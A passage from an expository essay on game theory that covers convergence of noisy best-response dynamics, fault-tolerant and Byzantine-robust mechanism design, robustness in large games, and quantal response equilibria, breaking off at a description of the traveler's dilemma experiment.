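| 4 | 3 | responds to player 2 with 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 5 | 1 | stays at 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 6 | 2 | returns to 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| 7 | 1 | stays at 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| 8 | 4 | responds to player 3 with 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

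Player 1 corrects herself two moves after her mistake, but player 2 has already reacted to it. Player 2 then corrects herself too late to stop player 3. The same thing happens after every mistake, because a later player in the chain always moves between two moves by the same player. The last player moves only once per pass, so she stays at 0 throughout the next pass.

She therefore ends a pass at 1 only if nobody slipped during it, which has probability (1 − p)^(2^(n−1)). Ferraioli and Penna set

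p = (1 − δ)/(δ · 2^(n−1))

and prove that if the last player starts at 0 and q is small enough, the probability of finding play at the equilibrium at any given time is at most δ. For n = 20 and δ = 0.1, this error rate is about 1.7 in 100,000. The bound is generous. With q at zero, the actual probability at that rate is about 0.012 percent, and an error rate of 0.44 in 100,000 would be enough to bring it down to 10 percent.

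Ferraioli and Penna add that play is also unlikely to have visited the equilibrium at any earlier time. Their proof does not establish this, and the claim is false for long runs. Each pass independently has a 0.012 percent chance of containing no slip, and a pass without slips ends with everyone at 1. After about 5,600 passes, play is more likely than not to have visited the equilibrium at least once. Such a visit lasts on average only about a ninth of a pass before the next slip.

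A pass for 20 players has 524,288 moves, so an error rate of 1.7 in 100,000 produces about nine mistakes per pass on average. Player 1 alone moves 262,144 times for each move by player 20. Although a designer could reasonably object that no real system would use such a schedule, the original theorem covers every schedule. Designers who rely on it can therefore ignore the order of moves, but only if players make no mistakes.

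The failure also occurs in a model of internet routing that follows the usual commercial pattern. Suppose every network in a chain can buy connectivity from either the network before it or one large provider. Each network most prefers the route all the way down the chain, followed by the direct route to the large provider. If network 1 switches to the large provider by mistake, network 2's route runs through network 1 to that provider. Network 2 prefers the direct route, so it switches too, as does each later network that moves while an earlier one is off the chain. The logit rule produces the same failure in the chain game if playing 1 at the wrong time lowers a player's payoff much more than playing 0 at the wrong time.

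Real routers make mistakes of a related kind. Suchara, Fabrikant and Rexford, in *BGP Safety with Spurious Updates*, show that timers and other internal features can make a router briefly announce a route it likes less than its best one. Even in simple networks, these announcements may stop routes from settling in the long term. This result does not depend on an exponentially long schedule, so the chain game is not the only reason to worry about routing in practice.

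### How small the error rate must be

Convergence returns if the error rate is low enough for the particular game and schedule. Ferraioli and Penna prove that play in any solvable game reaches the equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ, within a number of steps of order Rℓ log ℓ, whenever

p ≤ c/(ηRℓ log ℓ).

As before, ℓ is the number of removals needed to solve the game, and η is the largest number of players who ever move in the same step. R is a number of steps within which any given player gets a turn with probability at least 1 − ε. When players take turns in a fixed order, R equals n and ε is zero. If the schedule picks one player at random at each step, R is of order n log n. The constant c depends on δ, so a higher chance of success requires a lower error rate.

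The proof adds up the ways in which play can go wrong. Suppose play is already inside the smaller game that remains after some of the removals. It can leave only if somebody plays a removed action, which is a mistake. At most η players move in each step, so this happens within R steps with probability at most ηpR. The player who is due to make the next removal must also get a turn in that time, and she fails to get one with probability at most ε. One removal therefore fails with probability at most ηpR + ε, and the whole sequence of ℓ removals fails with probability at most

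ℓ(ηpR + ε).

This step is a union bound. It adds the probabilities of separate events, so it does not require mistakes to be independent, as in the earlier calculation for strict equilibria. The logarithm comes from random schedules, where ε is positive. A player is much less likely to miss her turn over several stretches of R steps, and on the order of log ℓ stretches are enough to reduce that probability to δ/(2ℓ). Missed turns then contribute at most δ/2 to the total, and the bound on p keeps the contribution of mistakes below δ/2 as well.

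If everyone is certain to move within R steps, ε is zero, the logarithm disappears, and the condition becomes p ≤ δ/(ηRℓ). The next table compares this guarantee, for δ = 0.1, with exact calculations for the 20-player chain game. All probabilities refer to the end of a pass in the long run.

| Order of moves | R | η | Chance of equilibrium at p = 1.7 in 100,000 | Highest p that gives a 90% chance | Highest p the proof allows |
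|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 20 in turn | 20 | 1 | 99.97% | 1 in 190 | 1 in 4,000 |
| From 20 to 1 in turn | 20 | 1 | 99.6% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| All at once | 1 | 20 | 99.6% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, … | 524,288 | 1 | 0.012% | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 105 million |

When the players move in order from 1 to 20, the next pass fully corrects any mistake. In the reverse order, each pass extends the correction by only one player, so a mistake by player 1 takes 20 passes to clear. The general bound is within a factor of two of the true value for the reverse order. It is too loose by a factor of about 20 for the first and last schedules, but it still correctly ranks the last one as by far the most fragile.

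The guarantee only covers reaching the equilibrium, and later mistakes will eventually move play away from it. The probability of leaving within t steps is at most ηpt. If one player moves at a time (η = 1) and errs with probability p = 1/4,000, play stays at the equilibrium for the next 400 steps with probability at least 90 percent. That is often long enough in practice, because many protocols stop once nobody has changed their action for a while.

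Outside the solvable games, the order of moves matters even without mistakes, as it did for the two friends and their cafés. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) reports a result by Heinrich and colleagues that, in games with randomly drawn payoffs, players who best respond one at a time converge to an equilibrium if their turns are random but generally fail to reach one if they move in a fixed cycle. Order also changes how small errors affect efficiency. *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (Penna, 2015) finds that, in a game where people spread jobs over machines, vanishing noise improves the worst long-run outcome if players move one at a time and makes it worse if they can move simultaneously.

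### When one player's mistakes give another a reason to deviate

Reaching the equilibrium most of the time does not guarantee that everybody wants to follow the protocol. Ferraioli and Penna show this with a two-player game in which L is a large number and the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | L + 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, L |

Top is strictly dominant for the row player, and Left is the column player's best response to Top. The equilibrium is the row player's favourite outcome overall and the column player's favourite once Bottom is eliminated. This is therefore a solvable game with a clear outcome, and neither player can gain by departing from best responses if no one makes mistakes.

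Let L = 200, and let both players use the logit rule, with one of them drawn at random to move at each step. Set the precision so that a mistake costing 1 has probability 0.01. This means that exp(β) is 99. The game has a potential Φ, equal to L + 2 for Top and Left, L + 1 for Top and Right, 0 for Bottom and Left, and L for Bottom and Right. In the long run, the probability of each pair of actions is proportional to exp(βΦ). (Ferraioli and Penna print a minus sign in the exponent, but their table and their later calculation require a plus.) Top and Left, Top and Right, and Bottom and Right therefore occur in the ratio 9,801 to 99 to 1, and Bottom and Left practically never occurs. The column player earns

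(9,801 × 1 + 1 × 200)/9,901 ≈ 1.01.

If the column player always plays Right instead, a mistake lowers the row player's payoff by only 1, so she plays Bottom 1 percent of the time. The column player gets 200 each time she does, for an average of 2. He gives up a nearly certain payoff of 1 but almost doubles his average payoff. The row player's average payoff falls from about 200 to about 1.

Always playing Right is better for the column player whenever L is greater than 1/p, so for every positive error rate there is a game in which he wants to deviate. Part of this incentive comes from the logit rule, because when he plays Right, the row player loses little from a mistake and so makes more of them. If both players instead err 1 percent of the time regardless of how much a mistake lowers their payoff, following the protocol earns him about 1.99, since he can exploit some mistakes without deviating.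 Always playing Right still earns 2, so he still wants to deviate in some games, but L must exceed about 197 instead of 100.

Ferraioli and Penna also look for payoffs that would remove the temptation. They assume that payoffs are never negative, that play goes on long enough to converge, and that p satisfies a bound like the one for convergence. Consider a player in a game with a clear outcome. The removals that come before her first one go ahead whatever she does. Outside a fraction of at most 2δ of the time, play therefore stays among outcomes that are no better for her than the equilibrium. Let E be her equilibrium payoff, M her highest payoff anywhere in the game and S her highest payoff among those remaining outcomes. Following the protocol earns her at least (1 − 2δ)E, and deviating earns her at most 2δM + S. Their theorem states that she has no reason to deviate if

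E ≥ (2δM + S)/(1 − 2δ).

As printed, S includes the equilibrium itself, so S equals E and the inequality cannot hold when payoffs are positive. The surrounding text, however, compares the equilibrium with every other outcome. On that reading, the condition rules out any deviation that keeps play away from the equilibrium, but it does not cover a player who stays near the equilibrium and deviates only occasionally. The proof does show that no deviation of either kind gains more than 2δ(M + E). For a given game and schedule, this bound goes to zero with the error rate.

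In the two-player game with L = 200, the column player has E = 1, M = 200 and S = 0. The condition implies that he has no reason to play Right all the time if the row player plays Bottom at most 1/201 of the time, or about 0.5 percent. Under the logit rule, the exact limit is 1/200. The strict-equilibrium formula g/(g + M) from the previous section also gives 1/201 for him. A designer can therefore get a usable estimate from the player's loss from deviating when nobody errs and the most he could gain from deviating when somebody does.

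### Games that elimination does not fully solve

Many games still have several possible outcomes after every never-best response has gone. Ferraioli and Penna give an example with two radio transmitters that interfere with each other. Each chooses a power level of 0, 1, 2 or 3 and pays that amount in energy. A transmission succeeds only if its power is higher than the other's, and success is worth slightly more than 1, say 1.5. Levels 2 and 3 are never best responses, because they cost more than success is worth. That leaves the following game:

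| | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0 | −1, −1 |

It has two equilibria without randomisation, and in each of them one transmitter sends while the other stays silent.

Ferraioli and Penna use the smaller game to bound how long play in the full game takes to reach an event, such as one of these equilibria, when the error rate p is low enough. Suppose play confined to the smaller game would reach the event in τ steps. If p is below both c₁/(ηRℓ log ℓ) and c₂/(ητ), where c₁ and c₂ depend on δ, then play in the full game reaches it within order Rℓ log ℓ + τ steps, with probability at least 1 − δ. The first limit makes mistakes rare enough for play to enter the smaller game, and the second makes them rare enough for play to stay there until the event happens. If the smaller game converges slowly, players must make fewer mistakes.

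This reduction is useful only if the smaller game is understood. If success is worth 3 to each transmitter and power levels run from 0 to 4, the smaller game has no equilibrium without randomisation. The transmitters keep raising their power above each other's until success is no longer worth the energy, then drop to zero and start again.

Even the way players break ties can matter. In another of Ferraioli and Penna's examples, the row player is indifferent between her two actions at the only equilibrium. If players keep their current action whenever it is among their best responses, play stays at the equilibrium forever. If they choose at random between equally good actions, the row player eventually switches, the column player reacts, and play cycles through all four combinations of actions. Both rules have an error rate of zero because they always choose a best response, so the error rate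 alone cannot determine what happens in such games.

### Mistakes that come from noisy messages

Players who respond perfectly to the messages they receive can still make mistakes if those messages are wrong. *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies players on a network who choose 0 or 1 and earn more when they match their neighbours. The players use the logit rule, but each message about a neighbour's action can be flipped with one probability or lost with another.

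The effect of noise in the messages depends on how a player uses them. If she responds to her average payoff over the noise, the long-run behaviour is exactly what it would be with perfect messages and a lower precision. The noise multiplies the precision β by 1 − 2f if messages are flipped with probability f, and by 1 − ε if they are lost with probability ε. With a flip rate of 10 percent, a precision of 2 has the same effect as a precision of 1.6 with perfect messages. If she instead treats a single noisy message from each neighbour as the truth, the results are close to those from averaging at low precision, but the difference grows as precision rises.

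For example, suppose a player has two neighbours who both play 1, and each message she receives is flipped 10 percent of the time. At a precision of 2, she fails to match them 1.8 percent of the time with perfect messages, 3.9 percent if she averages over the noise, and 11.4 percent if she acts on one message from each neighbour. As her precision grows without limit, her error rate falls to zero if she averages, but only to 10 percent if she acts on single messages. This is because exactly one message is wrong 18 percent of the time, in which case she guesses and is wrong half the time, and both messages are wrong 1 percent of the time.

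Akyol and Vasconcelos simulated 100 players on ring, grid, random and star networks. At a precision of 0.5 the two methods performed almost equally well, but at a precision of 2 averaging produced clearly better coordination, with less variation between runs. Repeating each message about 5 to 10 times recovered most of the difference. A player can also take a majority vote over the repeats. With a 10 percent flip rate, three repeats reduce the chance of misreading a neighbour to 2.8 percent, and five reduce it to 0.9 percent. An engineer whose error rate is too high for the schedule can therefore send more messages instead of redesigning the game.

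### Limiting the cost of a mistake instead of its frequency

A designer may also add randomness deliberately to help players escape poor equilibria. In *Truncated Noisy Best-Response Algorithms*, Singh and Brown (2026) let each player choose at random only among actions whose payoffs are within some tolerance b of her best response's payoff. They apply this to two players who share a goal with diminishing returns, so each contribution adds less when more is already in place. Each player's payoff is what she adds to the shared total.

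Suppose one drone can watch area X or area Y, and another can watch area X or area Z. Watching X is worth 0.55, Y 0.45 and Z 0.10, and a second drone watching the same area adds nothing. The best arrangement puts the first drone on Y and the second on X, for a total of 1. If the first is on X and the second on Z, the total is only 0.65, but moving either drone alone would reduce it by 0.10, so drones that always choose a best response stay there forever.

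With a tolerance of 0.12, the first drone sometimes moves to Y even though it loses 0.10 by doing so. The second then gains 0.45 by moving from Z to X. After that, either drone would lose 0.45 by moving, far more than the tolerance, so they keep the best arrangement.

Earlier work had shown that every equilibrium in such games is worth at least half the best possible total. Taking that total as 1, Singh and Brown prove that play always settles into a set of states in which at least one is worth more than 1/2 + b and none is worth less than 1/2 − 3b/2. For b = 0.12, these limits are 0.62 and 0.32. If the set does not include the best possible state, the lower limit rises to 1/2 − b/2. If such a set contains a state worth 1/2 − d, for some d > 0, its best state must be worth more than 1/2 + b + d.

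These limits do not depend on how often players choose each permitted action, as long as each has some chance of being chosen. A player could take a second-best action half the time or once in a million moves, and play could still settle into the same sets of states. The rate affects only how long that takes and how often play visits each state. In the chain game, by contrast, the rate determines nearly everything, and a player may lose very little by a slip. But Singh and Brown's guarantees cover only two players, and they require that no player ever loses more than b by a mistake. Software can enforce that limit when the randomness is deliberate, but not when a machine has broken down.

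## Mechanisms that tolerate arbitrary faulty players

A broken machine can do anything, and a person who has misread the rules is almost as hard to predict. Eliaz points out that a designer may know exactly what each participant wants but not who will choose badly, or how. He therefore limits only the number of faulty players, to at most k out of n.

Faulty players may be careless or malicious, belong to a minority whose preferences nobody knows, or still be learning the game. If at most k players are learning at once, a fault-tolerant mechanism gives the right outcome in every round, including the early ones.

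### Eliaz's equilibrium

In a k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium, each player's equilibrium action remains a best response when up to k other players act arbitrarily and the rest play their equilibrium actions.

The condition becomes stricter as k rises. When k is zero, nobody else deviates, and the condition is the same as Nash equilibrium. When k is n − 1, all the other players may do anything, so each equilibrium action must be weakly dominant.

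Fault-tolerant behavior can still lead to a bad outcome. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is weakly dominant, so truthful bidding is fault tolerant for every k. But a single faulty bidder who bids far too much can win the object even when someone else values it more.

For fault-tolerant implementation, Eliaz therefore requires the mechanism to implement the choice rule in k-fault-tolerant equilibrium. He also requires that if any k or fewer players depart from such an equilibrium, the outcome is still one that the rule selects. He assumes that the players know one another's preferences but the designer does not.

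### Seven engineers and a majority vote

Suppose a city wants to build a tunnel under a river if the ground is firm and a bridge if it is soft. Seven engineers know which it is, and all share the city's preferences. The city asks each engineer whether the ground is firm or soft and follows the majority. At most two engineers are faulty.

Suppose the ground is soft and the equilibrium is for everyone to report "soft". Even if two engineers are faulty, at least four of a non-faulty engineer's six colleagues will report "soft". Four is a majority, so the city builds a bridge whatever she reports, and she has no reason to lie. Truth-telling is therefore fault tolerant, and no two faulty engineers can change the outcome.

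If all seven engineers report "firm" when the ground is soft, no engineer can change the outcome by telling the truth, because at least four of the other six still report "firm" whatever two faulty ones do. The unanimous lie is therefore also fault tolerant, even though it produces a tunnel that none of the seven wants. Both truth-telling and this lie are stable under the majority rule because no single report affects the outcome.

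Eliaz's general mechanism gives a minority a limited power to overrule the majority. Each player announces everyone's preferences, an outcome and a whole number. With seven players and k = 2, the rules are as follows:

1. If at least five players announce the same preferences and the same outcome, and the choice rule selects that outcome for those preferences, it is the result.
2. If exactly four do so, their outcome is the result unless the other three agree on an alternative that none of them would prefer if the preferences announced by the four were true. The three then get their alternative.
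3. In all other cases, the player with the highest number gets the outcome she announced.

Under the condition in the second rule, challengers can win only by asking for something they would not want if the majority were telling the truth. Suppose the ground is soft, but all seven engineers announce firm ground and a tunnel. If two faulty engineers switch to soft ground and a bridge, a third can join them. The rule gives them the bridge because all three would prefer a tunnel on firm ground. The third engineer wants a bridge because the ground is soft, so she joins, and the lie is not fault tolerant. If everyone announces the truth, three challengers could switch and get a tunnel in the same way, but a non-faulty engineer would not join them because she prefers the bridge.

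This works only if the choice rule is k-monotonic. Suppose the rule selects outcome c under one set of preferences but not under a second. Then there must be an alternative b and a group of at least k + 1 players who all like c at least as much as b under the first set, and at least one of them must prefer b to c under the second. The city's rule satisfies this condition because all seven engineers' rankings change with the ground. When k = 0, the condition is the monotonicity that Maskin found necessary for implementation in Nash equilibrium.

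Eliaz also requires no veto power, which means that the rule selects any outcome that at least n − 1 players rank first. He proves that a designer can implement every choice rule with these two properties if there are at least three players and

k < n/2 − 1.

This bound keeps the faulty players in a minority even when one non-faulty player joins them. With seven players, it allows two faulty players. If the rule has no veto power and always selects a single outcome, k-monotonicity is necessary as well as sufficient.

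### Giving away an apartment

The contest over whole numbers in the third rule is a mathematical device that few people would use in practice. Eliaz gives simpler mechanisms for trade among people with different goods and for awarding a single object.

Suppose a charity wants to give an apartment to whichever of seven applicants values it most, and the applicants know who that is. Each applicant would most like to have it herself, would next prefer that it go to the person who values it most, and would rather the charity kept it than gave it to anyone else. Each applicant names a recipient and a group of applicants. A recipient named by five or more gets the apartment. If exactly four agree, their choice gets it unless the other three all name the same person outside their trio, in which case that person gets it.

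Suppose Ana values the apartment most. If everyone names her, two faulty applicants cannot change the result. A third could join them and overturn it, but the apartment would then go to neither her nor Ana. The three cannot choose one of their own members, so no applicant can use two faulty ones to win the apartment for herself. If everyone names Ben instead and two faulty applicants switch to Ana, a third has a reason to join them.

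The named groups matter only when the votes are more scattered. The charity then keeps the apartment unless a single largest group of at least three agrees on one of its members as the recipient and that member has named the group correctly. Because of this exception, some pattern of faults always gives an applicant a reason to change her announcement, so no scattered vote is fault tolerant.

These mechanisms still have bad Nash equilibria. If all seven engineers lie under Eliaz's general mechanism and each is certain that nobody is faulty, no one can gain by telling the truth, because six matching announcements decide the outcome. Eliaz replies that players could sustain such an equilibrium only if they knew one another's exact predictions about the faulty players, whereas a fault-tolerant equilibrium needs no predictions. This answer is reasonable for strangers who play once, but less convincing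 for a group in which everyone has always reported "firm".

The mechanism also depends on the assumed k, and Eliaz concedes that one built for k faults may fail for k − 1. The engineers' simple majority vote is an example. If three engineers may be faulty, any engineer who plans to lie has to allow for a three-to-three split among the others, where her report decides the outcome and she prefers the truth. Truth-telling is then the only fault-tolerant equilibrium, and any three faulty engineers still leave a majority of four. The vote thus works for k = 3 but fails for k = 2. (Three faults exceed Eliaz's general bound, and the vote copes with them only because the engineers all want the same thing.)

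### Coalitions as well as faults

Computer scientists call machines Byzantine if they may do anything, and traditionally assume that all other machines follow their instructions. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) replaces the obedient machines with self-interested players who may also conspire. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can make any of its members better off by deviating together. It is t-immune if no group of up to t faulty players can make anyone else worse off. In a (k, t)-robust equilibrium, no coalition of up to k players can gain even while up to t others behave arbitrarily.

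For coalitions of one, this last condition is Eliaz's definition with t in place of k. Immunity is a separate requirement. Truthful bidding in a second-price auction is fault tolerant for any number of faults, but it is not even 1-immune, because a single excessively high bid can deprive the rightful winner of her profit. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) illustrates the difference with a group of people bargaining. Each gets 2 if everyone stays at the table, but if anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get nothing. No coalition gains by leaving, but one person who leaves reduces everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0.

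Abraham and colleagues apply these ideas to secret sharing. A dealer splits a secret into n shares, all of which are needed to recover it. If each player wants to learn the secret and prefers that the others don't, she does best to collect their shares and withhold her own. To deter this, a trusted mediator runs a series of rounds, each time handing out shares of the real secret with probability α and shares of a worthless dummy otherwise. The players can tell whether the secret was real only after exchanging shares, and the protocol stops for good if anyone withholds.

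Suppose a player's payoff is 3 if everyone learns the secret, 6 if she alone learns it, and 0 if nobody does. Withholding then earns 6α on average and sharing earns 3, so sharing is a best response as long as α is at most ½. When α is ½, the players need two rounds on average. A higher payoff from learning the secret alone would require a smaller α and more rounds.

The players can replace the mediator with a joint computation that reveals to each player only her own result. If coalitions contain fewer than a third of the players, the designer does not need to know the payoffs. If they contain at least a third but fewer than half, she needs some information about the payoffs. Larger coalitions also require cryptography, and the guarantee becomes approximate. If there are n players, coalitions have up to k members and up to t other players are faulty, the version that needs no knowledge of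 payoffs requires n > 3(k + t). Tolerating a coalition of two and one faulty player therefore requires at least ten players. Faulty players can still lie about their own data, so the method suits calculations such as a median, which a few false entries barely change.

In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) built working software for a similar mixture of participants. Their model has Byzantine machines, altruistic ones that follow the protocol even when it is against their interest, and rational ones that deviate whenever they benefit from it. In the stricter of their two classes of protocol, rational machines do best by following the instructions exactly. In the looser class, they may deviate, but the service still keeps its guarantees. They assume that at most (n − 2)/3 of the n machines are Byzantine and do not rely on any being altruistic.

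They also assume that a rational participant expects the maximum number of Byzantine machines, acting in whatever way hurts her most. Her strategy therefore has to be a best response only to the most harmful pattern of faults, whereas Eliaz requires a best response to every pattern. The weaker requirement makes protocols easier to design, but a participant who expects fewer faults may have a reason to deviate.

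One backup system lets members of a group store copies of one another's files. If a machine signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data, its two signed messages prove the fault. A failure to reply is harder to punish, because outsiders cannot tell whether the accused machine or its accuser is lying. The other machines therefore refuse to serve a machine that doesn't reply and give extra work to one that replies late. The prototype backed up 100 megabytes to ten machines in under four minutes, and the owner could recover the data even if three machines failed.

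The service must control its membership, since one person with many identities could exceed the limit on Byzantine machines. Participants who collude also count as Byzantine. *TRAP* (2021) models such alliances directly and assumes that Byzantine players give all the gains from an attack to their rational accomplices.

### When size alone gives protection

Many games with large numbers of players tolerate faults without any special design. *Large Games* (Gradwohl and Kalai, 2021) reviews the conditions for this. The main one is a bound, δ, on how much one player's change of action can alter another player's payoff. If t players are faulty, they can change another player's payoff from any given action by at most tδ. At worst, they lower the payoff from that player's equilibrium action by tδ and raise the payoff from an alternative by tδ, so the player can gain at most 2tδ by leaving a Nash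 equilibrium.

Gradwohl and Kalai's running example is a pandemic in which each of n people either stays home or goes out. Staying home has a fixed payoff, say 0.4, and the payoff from going out is 1 minus the fraction of other people who are out. In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone goes out with probability 0.6, which makes the two choices equally good. Suppose 50 of 1,001 people are faulty. The average payoff from going out is then 0.38 if all 50 go out and 0.43 if they all stay home. A non-faulty person could gain at most 0.012 on average by changing her behaviour.

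For strict equilibria, the error rate that guaranteed stability fell as the group grew, because a single mistake could do as much damage in a large group as in a small one. Here, each player's influence shrinks in proportion to the size of the group. *Fault tolerance in large games* shows that if every player's influence is low enough, all Nash equilibria tolerate a number of faults proportional to n, the number of players. If influence can be high but payoffs depend only on how many players choose each action, at least one equilibrium tolerates a number proportional to √n. Both results allow a player to gain a small amount ε by deviating, so they are weaker than Eliaz's definition.

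*Large Robust Games* (Kalai, 2004) proves that equilibria of large simultaneous games survive when the rules let players move in sequence, see some of the others' choices or revise their own. The 2002 draft of the paper assumes that each player's private characteristics are independent of the others' and that her payoff depends continuously on the proportions of players with each combination of characteristics and action. Under these conditions, the probability that anyone ever has a chance to gain more than ε by deviating falls exponentially with the number of players.

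Kalai also shows how one influential player can remove this robustness. An expert chooses between two computers, and everyone else earns 1 for matching the expert's choice and 0 otherwise. If the expert is equally likely to prefer either computer, it is an equilibrium for all the others to toss coins. This equilibrium fails if they can see the expert's choice first, and it is not fault tolerant either. If a faulty expert always picks the same computer, each of the others gains 0.5 on average by picking it too, even if there are a million of them.

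### What the standard excludes

Critics can object that protection against every possible fault is too much to demand. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* acknowledges that games generally have no (k, t)-robust equilibrium except when k = 1 and t = 0, which is ordinary Nash equilibrium. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic models of cryptocurrency security, cites a proof that no protocol is (k, t)-robust if any machine may crash and communication is necessary but lowers the sender's payoff. If all the machines that need a message have crashed, sending it lowers the sender's payoff for no benefit, so sending cannot be a best response to every pattern of faults. A designer who knows that players rarely make mistakes that greatly reduce their own payoffs, as under the logit rule, hardly needs such broad protection.

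Fault tolerance also excludes choice rules that many people would want. Suppose a rule lets a homeowner decide whether to sell her house, even if all six neighbours disagree. The owner may be the only one who prefers keeping the house to selling it, so the rule fails k-monotonicity for any positive k. Eliaz uses the same argument to exclude dictatorship. More generally, if a single-valued rule can be implemented in Nash equilibrium but is not k-monotonic, it must sometimes select an outcome even though at least n − k players strictly prefer the same alternative. (Eliaz gives the number as n − 1, which is correct only for k = 1.) With seven players and two possible faults, this affects rules that protect one or two people against everyone else.

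Eliaz excludes this rule because he requires the outcome to match the homeowner's true preferences even when she is faulty, and nobody else's report can be trusted to supply those preferences when they conflict with the neighbours' wishes. A designer who accepts that owners will sometimes make mistakes about their own houses can keep the rule by dropping that requirement, but this does not work when the mistake harms other people.

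Some researchers weaken the standard instead. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) counts a coalition as a threat only if its plan is itself stable against further deviations. If the designer can change the players' available actions, or bluff about doing so, protocols that meet this weaker standard need only three players when messages arrive on schedule and four when they do not. Other researchers accept that malicious players will do some harm and measure the welfare lost.

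### A small preference for honesty

Ortner (2015), in *Direct Implementation with Minimally Honest Individuals*, keeps Eliaz's equilibrium but assumes that players strictly prefer to tell the truth whenever lying would gain them nothing. The designer asks everyone for the state of the world. If more than half report the same state, she chooses the outcome that the choice rule assigns to it. Otherwise she chooses a fixed default, which need not be bad for anyone. With n ≥ 5 players, of whom at most k < n/2 − 1 are faulty, this mechanism implements every choice rule that assigns one outcome to each state, including rules that are not monotonic.

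Suppose the ground is soft but all seven engineers now want a tunnel whatever the ground is like. Eliaz's method cannot help the city, because the engineers' preferences no longer depend on the ground. Under Ortner's mechanism, the unanimous lie fails because no single report would change the outcome, so each engineer would rather be honest.

If exactly four engineers lie and three tell the truth, each liar is decisive and gets the tunnel she wants, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But a liar must allow for one of the three truth-tellers reporting "firm" by mistake. Her own lie would then be unnecessary and she would prefer to tell the truth, so the equilibrium is not fault tolerant. If all the engineers tell the truth, the equilibrium is fault tolerant, because with at most two faults no non-faulty engineer can change the outcome by lying.

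With fewer than five players, truth-telling can fail. If one of three players reports a false state, a second player who likes the resulting outcome can join her to form a majority.

Ortner's result depends heavily on players worrying about faults. All seven engineers prefer the equilibrium with four liars to the truthful one, so four who trust one another have good reason to coordinate on it. Truth-telling is therefore not 4-resilient in the sense of Abraham and colleagues. The result is most persuasive when players cannot communicate and each suspects that someone will make a mistake.

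Ortner also considers players who best-respond in each round to the previous one and occasionally make random mistakes. One mistake is enough to start a path from any other combination of reports to one where everyone tells the truth, but at least two are needed to lead play away from it. The players therefore spend nearly all their time telling the truth as the error rate goes to zero. The expected time to reach that state grows only in inverse proportion to the error rate, whatever the number of players.

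### Private information

Eliaz and Ortner assume that players know everything relevant. In *Fault Tolerant Bayesian Implementation in Exchange Economies*, Doghmi and Ziad (2007) let each person in a trading economy know only part of the state of the world. They adapt Eliaz's equilibrium and k-monotonicity to expected payoffs and obtain the same bound, k < n/2 − 1.

The extension also requires that any k players could identify the true state by pooling what they know. If k = 1, every player must know the state, so no relevant information is private, while if k = 2, any two players must be able to work out the state together. The extension therefore covers witnesses who saw overlapping parts of an event, but not bidders who each know only their own valuation.

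*Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* (2014) defines approximate equilibria for games with private information, in which players may gain up to ε by deviating. The strongest version limits the gains of coalitions of up to r players even when up to k others behave arbitrarily.

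## Mistakes that become rarer as they cost more

Eliaz's designer assumes nothing about what a faulty player will do. Experiments suggest that she could often assume more, because people make mistakes that lose them a little much more often than mistakes that lose them a lot. Economists who take this view want predictions to include mistakes. In such a prediction, every player errs a little and expects the others to err, so each player's errors change what the others ought to do. These reactions can move play far from a Nash equilibrium, even a strict one that survives every kind of vanishing tremble.

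### From noisy evaluation to the logit rule

The idea comes from psychology. When people are asked which of two sounds is louder, they are rarely wrong if the difference is large, but they come close to guessing if it is small. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, treat comparisons of expected payoffs in the same way, so players rarely choose an action that is much worse than the alternative but choose almost at random when the expected payoffs are close.

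Suppose a player adds a random error to the expected payoff of each action and picks the action with the highest total. The errors are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution, under which an error is at most e with probability exp(−exp(−βe − γ)). The constant γ, about 0.577, makes the average error zero. For an action with expected payoff π, the quantity

T = exp(−β(π + error) − γ)

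then exceeds t with probability exp(−t·exp(βπ)). This makes T behave like the waiting time for an event that occurs at a constant rate of exp(βπ), and the action with the highest total has the shortest wait. When several such events race, each comes first with probability equal to its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The player therefore picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βπ), which is the logit rule.

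With two actions and β = 1, a player picks the worse one 27 percent of the time if it lowers her payoff by 1, and 0.7 percent of the time if it lowers her payoff by 5. Her expected loss is 0.27 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. For any payoff difference, her expected loss from a choice between two actions is at most about 0.28/β. Under this rule, a player's own mistakes do her little harm on average, and the serious damage comes from how other players react.

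Players' reactions to one another matter because each player's expected payoffs depend on the others' choice probabilities. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, define a quantal response equilibrium as a set of choice probabilities that result when everyone expects them and responds with noise. They prove that such an equilibrium exists. With the logit rule, it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish, and in generic games following it to this limit selects a single Nash equilibrium.

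### The traveler's dilemma

In the traveler's dilemma, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, two travelers lose identical luggage and must each claim compensation from the airline. The airline pays both the lower claim. If the claims differ, it also takes a penalty of R from the higher claimant and gives a reward of R to the lower one.

Suppose claims can be any whole number of cents from 80 to 200. If both travelers plan to claim 200, either gains R − 1 by claiming 199 instead. The same argument applies to every matching claim above 80, so for any R above one cent the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 80. Eliminating claims one at a time, starting with 200 and then 199, also leaves only 80, so two travelers who took turns best responding would end up there.

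Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt published an experiment on this game in 1999. Holt, in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*, describes sessions of about 10 to 12 people, whom the experimenters paired at random in each of ten rounds. The first part of the experiment produced these approximate averages:

| Penalty and reward | Average claim in round 1 | Later rounds |
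|---|---|---|
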